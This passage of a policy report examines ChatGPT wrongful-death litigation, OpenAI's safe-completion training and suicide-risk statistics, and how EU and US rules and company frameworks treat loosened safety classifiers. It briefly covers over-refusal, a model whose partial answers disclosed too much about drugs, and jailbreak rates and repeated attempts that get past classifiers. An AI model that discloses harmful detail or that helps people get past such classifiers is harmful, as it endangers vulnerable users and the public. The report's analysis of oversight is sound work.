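No trial has tested either account. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case. The court found that the suits shared questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, but that finding does not address whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

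On 4 August 2026, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Safe completions

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either help fully or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes a method that judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples that reason about the written safety policy. It is then trained with a reward that scores each answer on safety and helpfulness. An unsafe answer loses points in proportion to the harm it could do. An answer can gain points by giving the user what they asked for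 or by helping indirectly, such as by offering a safer alternative.

A flat refusal is safe but receives little reward for helpfulness, so the model learns to give as much help as it safely can. Because penalties are proportional to severity, training discourages detailed dangerous instructions more strongly than a slightly careless remark. If every unsafe answer received the same penalty, the model would have no incentive to make its worst failures milder.

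In OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025, the approved response to someone who wanted ideas for taunting a gay schoolmate was a one-line refusal. By October, the approved response was to decline to write taunts about anyone's identity and offer to think of jokes that put nobody down. OpenAI kept the flat refusal for a request about multiplying a dangerous pathogen, where even a partial answer might help an attacker.

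OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained with safe completions, with its earlier model o3, and ran controlled experiments. Models trained with safe completions were safer on dual-use questions, had less severe failures, and were substantially more helpful. Human and automated graders both preferred them to models trained to refuse. The controlled experiments are better evidence for the method because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. If the results hold up elsewhere, safe completions reduce both kinds of error at once.

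These results concern dual-use questions, though. In a conversation with a suicidal person, each of several hundred replies might pass as safe while together they keep the person from seeking help. Partial answers can also disclose too much, as some of Fable 5.1's answers about drugs did. And tests of over-refusal that count only flat refusals will record an improvement even if the partial answers are useless. Later work has tried to keep more of the old caution. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the refusal and steers the rest of the reply towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

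### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI published its first detailed estimates on 27 October 2025 in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They accompanied an update to GPT-5 that the company had released on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Staff wrote detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation and how ChatGPT should respond, and checked the definitions with outside clinicians. They then estimated how common such conversations were and how often the response fell short:

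| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, August GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Acceptable replies on hard tests, October GPT-5 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
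| Fall in undesired replies in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

The 0.15% covers users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two figures can't be combined. Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is over a million people. This figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal.

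Detection errors can greatly distort rates this low. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. It did not publish the system's error rates.

For suicide and self-harm, the three measures of improvement agree fairly well. Failures on the hard tests fell by about 61%, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the 65% reduction in real use and the 52% reduction clinicians found in comparison with an older model. The measures for psychosis are harder to reconcile. Failures on the automated tests fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, but clinicians saw an improvement of only 39% over GPT-4o. Either the August version of GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in these conversations, or the automated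 graders were more lenient than the clinicians. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance.

Clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so they disagreed about whether ChatGPT had behaved well in about one in four. A perfect score would therefore mean that the model met OpenAI's definition, which many clinicians might dispute in particular cases.

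The most important missing number is the failure rate in real use. OpenAI reported only that it fell by 65%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. OpenAI also did not report how often the updated model treated people as suicidal when they were not.

Independent evidence is scarcer and less precise. RAND Corporation researchers, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide. They concluded that all three needed "further refinement", Fortune (2025) reported. The study appeared on the day the Raines sued, before the October update, so it can't show whether the update fixed the problems it found.

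### Small failure rates at ChatGPT's scale

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's tests give some idea of what different failure rates would mean if each of these people had one critical exchange with ChatGPT:

| Failure rate | Source of the rate | People affected each week |
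|---|---|---|
| 9% | Failures on the hard self-harm test | 121,500 |
| 5% | Upper limit from OpenAI's test of long conversations | 67,500 |
| 0.3% | Rule of three, for a perfect score on 1,000 tests | 4,050 |

The first two rows are not estimates of what happens in practice, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. It warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A reply may also have failed because it omitted something helpful, rather than because it encouraged suicide. The last row applies even to a model that never failed, because OpenAI's test has only just over 1,000 conversations.

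ChatGPT would have to fail fewer than one in 13,500 of these people to keep the number below 100 a week. To demonstrate that directly, OpenAI would need about 40,000 independent, realistic tests without a failure.

ChatGPT has to be even more reliable for people who talk to it constantly, because each reply is another chance to fail. According to his family's figures, Adam Raine had about 50 chats a day containing self-harm language in April, or about 357 a week. To give someone like him a 95% chance of a week without a bad reply, ChatGPT could fail no more than about once in 7,000 replies. This assumes that failures are independent, which they probably aren't in a long conversation, because the model bases each reply on the earlier ones, including any that went wrong.

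## What laws and company frameworks require when safeguards are loosened

When Anthropic loosened Fable's classifiers, it decided for itself how much to publish about the effect on misses. A nuclear plant owner seeking regulatory approval for a similar change usually has to estimate the added risk first, as Regulatory Guide 1.174 describes. Since 2025, outside rules have applied to AI developers, but they mostly cover the release of new models. A company that loosens a safeguard on a model it already sells has to work out from those rules whether it must reassess the risk, tell anyone or keep a record.

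### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms such models could cause. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

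For each of these risks, the company defines measurable tiers of model capability and describes the safeguards a model would need at each tier. It may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Like IEC 61511 for chemical plants, the Code lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. But a plant's engineers must convert that level of risk into a maximum probability of failure on demand, while the Code doesn't require an AI company to convert it into a minimum recall.

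The company must also include a safety margin. In the Code, this means the gap between the risk the company estimates and the most risk it would accept, not a band of blocked requests. The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that underestimate a model, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. A company that loosens a classifier uses up some of this margin. That may be acceptable, but only if the margin was wide enough to begin with, and the Code gives no figure for its width.

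All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must justify the decision to release the model and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company could write that its justification fails if recall drops below 98%, which would give it a definite trigger for reassessment, like the trip pressure in a plant's specification. The Code doesn't require companies to be this specific.

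After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include new capabilities, new uses, serious incidents, near misses and better methods of testing. They don't include a decision to weaken a safeguard, although the list is not exhaustive. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It then normally has five business days after approving the updated report to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, with a changelog explaining what changed and why.

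Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances", such as its access to tools, have stayed the same. Safeguards aren't on that list, so a company might argue that it can loosen a classifier and still skip the update.

Another provision requires the company to review its general safety framework if safeguards have become "materially less effective" in a way likely to change the risk materially. The review covers whether the company's procedures are still adequate and whether staff follow them. The review could lead to a new assessment of the model, but the provision doesn't require one.

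The record-keeping rule is the most likely to catch a small change, because it applies whether or not the change is material. Companies must keep a detailed, current description of their safeguards and a record of key decisions about risk, and the AI Office can ask for both. They must keep the description for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code doesn't make clear whether they must also keep earlier versions, which an inspector would need in order to see what a company had loosened.

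Companies file serious-incident reports only after harm has occurred. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. It must later provide an analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed. If a looser threshold contributed to a death, the AI Office might first learn of the change from that analysis.

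### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models, the largest and most advanced ones:

| Law | In force | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The first of the three, with 15 days to report an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

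California's *SB 53* requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a transparency report, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies, so it sets its own test for when a modified model requires a report.

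Developers must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and justify it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same deadline in Illinois. This duty applies to changes in the document, which may not mention the safeguard being loosened. A company that has promised 99% recall must publicly revise its framework before it can settle for 97%, whereas a company that has promised only "appropriate classifiers" can make the same change without revising it. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

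Two other parts of SB 53 could matter more. A large developer must comply with its published framework, so a specific promise in it about a safeguard is legally binding. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company would be taking a legal risk if it announced fewer false alarms and "no loss of protection" while its own tests showed three times as many misses on biological weapons. If it announced only the fall in false alarms, a violation would be much harder to prove.

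These provisions apply only to catastrophes, which under SB 53 means single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could loosen ChatGPT's rules on self-harm without triggering them, even though the harm across separate conversations might add up to far more than 50 deaths. The EU Code is wider in this respect because its incident reporting covers even a single death. Neither California nor the EU treats a rise in missed harmful requests as a reportable incident in itself.

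The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office may be able to clarify which changes developers have to report. Until it does, New York's main advantage is faster incident reporting, which is of little use if loosening a safeguard doesn't count as an incident.

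Illinois comes closest to enabling an outsider to notice a loosened safeguard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's framework requirements. The auditor could ask to see test results if the framework required tests before each classifier update, but might have nothing to check if it required no tests.

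Illinois also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously, to update those employees every month, and to send summaries to the company's directors every quarter (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). This could help in the cases the other rules miss, because an engineer who has seen the recall figures before and after an update knows more about that update than any regulator does.

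### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and has a separate framework for its own policy. The compliance framework covers how the company grades dangerous capabilities, limits the risks, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow this document and to explain in it what the company counts as a substantial modification. When it presented the framework in December 2025, Anthropic also backed a national transparency standard under which developers would update their published documents after substantially modifying a model.

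Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, contains the most specific promise about classifiers in any of these texts. To prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers. It says it may change the details but will keep the measures equally or more robust over time and publish updates in its Risk Reports.

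The policy has no equivalent promise for cybersecurity. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against people's intentions, and the automation of research. The classifier promise therefore applies to the biology updates of August and November but not to the cybersecurity updates of September and November.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it describes a safeguard in one report, it must either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes", usually in a later report, and discuss how they affect the overall risk. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The public may learn of a change as late as six months after it reaches customers. The policy calls for an earlier analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but has no similar rule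 for when it significantly weakens a safeguard.

The last report appeared in August, so the next is due by February 2027. It should show whether Anthropic considers the November biology update noteworthy.

### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most direct clause on rivals being less careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares version 2, from April 2025, with the EU Code and other companies' frameworks. Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

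OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would already have made the world more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. Google DeepMind reasoned similarly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It warned that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because society gains little from one company's precautions if the others take none.

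Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rewrote its whole policy around this problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

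Anthropic's policy has no clause that lets it loosen a particular safeguard because a competitor has. But Anthropic may justify continuing with a risky model partly by marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other companies' models already cause. It must then describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Normally the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

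Competition can also make Anthropic more cautious. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its rivals at that level can show strong safety measures, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case for safety or match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its work.

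The marginal-risk argument, that loosening a safeguard adds little danger, is sound when the same help is available elsewhere, as with Fable 5.1's searches of source code. But the comparison must be between equally capable models. A competitor's model that answers every question about viruses adds little danger if it knows much less about them, so its availability doesn't by itself justify loosening the safeguards on a more capable model.

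A more serious problem is that several companies can use the argument in turn. Suppose three companies each run classifiers with 99% recall, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose classifier has 90%. The first company lowers its recall to 95%. The second can then point to two looser rivals and lower its own to 93%, and the third can go to 92%. All three are still stricter than the competitor with the weakest safeguards, but their miss rates have risen from 1% to between 5% and 8%. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully add to the risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

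Such clauses could add to the shift in the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues describe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the company more broadly, arguing that it can be the best available option and still be insufficient. Anthropic partly accepts this point in its policy, which requires it to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own contribution is small.

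The EU Code doesn't require a company to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exception doesn't cover classifiers, and the company must still find the model's risks acceptable before selling it.

### A hypothetical classifier update

Suppose a company updates a classifier that screens for biological weapons but leaves the model behind it unchanged. The update cuts the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% and lowers recall from 99% to 97%. In a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, it prevents about 5,000 false blocks and raises expected misses from one to three. Accepting two more misses for 5,000 fewer false blocks is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 2,500 times as bad as a false block, which few people would accept for biological weapons.

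The company could describe the same update as a loss of just two percentage points, but that figure doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 10% chance of getting past the old classifier at least once and a 26% chance of getting past the new one.

| | Reassess the risk? | Tell anyone? | Keep a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Before release, if the change materially undermines the original justification | AI Office, if the report needs updating | Yes |
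| California, New York and Illinois | Probably not, unless the company's framework requires it | Probably not, unless the framework has to change | Depends on the framework |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In the next Risk Report, if the change is noteworthy | The public, within about six months | Yes, if noteworthy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | If the existing report on safeguards no longer applies | The public, if the reason is a competitor | Probably, in a new safeguards report |
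| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | If the change affects the safety case | Mainly internal reviewers | Probably, in the safety case |

It would be a weak argument for the company to tell the AI Office that it changed only a separate program, not the model, because the Code's glossary treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the same model. The outcome would depend on the word "materially". If the original Model Report showed that 95% recall was enough, its justification still holds at 97%. If the report relied on 99%, the drop to 97% triples the misses and undermines the justification, so the company must reassess the risk before releasing the update. If the report gave no figure, the company decides whether the change is material, and the AI Office may not learn of it unless it asks for the records.

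Under the state laws, the company has a better case for doing nothing. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and updating a separate classifier doesn't change that model, so the company can argue that it has not substantially modified it. The opposing argument is that the law is meant to make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and the classifier is a large part of how they manage it when customers use the model. A framework could settle the question by defining substantial modification to include weakening safeguards. New York's new office could also settle it with a rule, if its powers extend that far.

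Anthropic's promise is open to two interpretations. Its first Constitutional Classifiers let through 4.4% of deliberate attempts to get around them. The classifier in this example misses 3% of harmful requests in general, which is a different measure, so the two rates can't be compared to show that it meets the minimum. The further promise of equal or greater robustness "over time" seems to rule out a tripling of misses, but Anthropic could reply that robustness means resistance to jailbreaks, and that the new classifier resists those as well as the old one did.

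OpenAI's framework calls for a new review when a significant change in how the company offers a model means the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind bases a release on a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and can revise the case in response to monitoring after release. If an update loosened safeguards, a careful employee at either company would probably send it for review, but one under pressure to reduce complaints could call it routine tuning.

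None of these texts explicitly requires a company to measure recall on the same harmful requests before and after an update. Without that measurement, the company may not know that it has a change to report. If an update raises the miss rate from 1% to 3%, a test of 100 independent harmful requests has about a one-in-five chance of showing no more than one miss, the number expected from the old classifier. With 1,000 requests, the company would expect about 30 misses instead of 10, a difference it could hardly overlook. The EU Code lists large enough samples and checks of statistical significance among the signs of a sound evaluation, which gives the AI Office some grounds to ask for the larger test.
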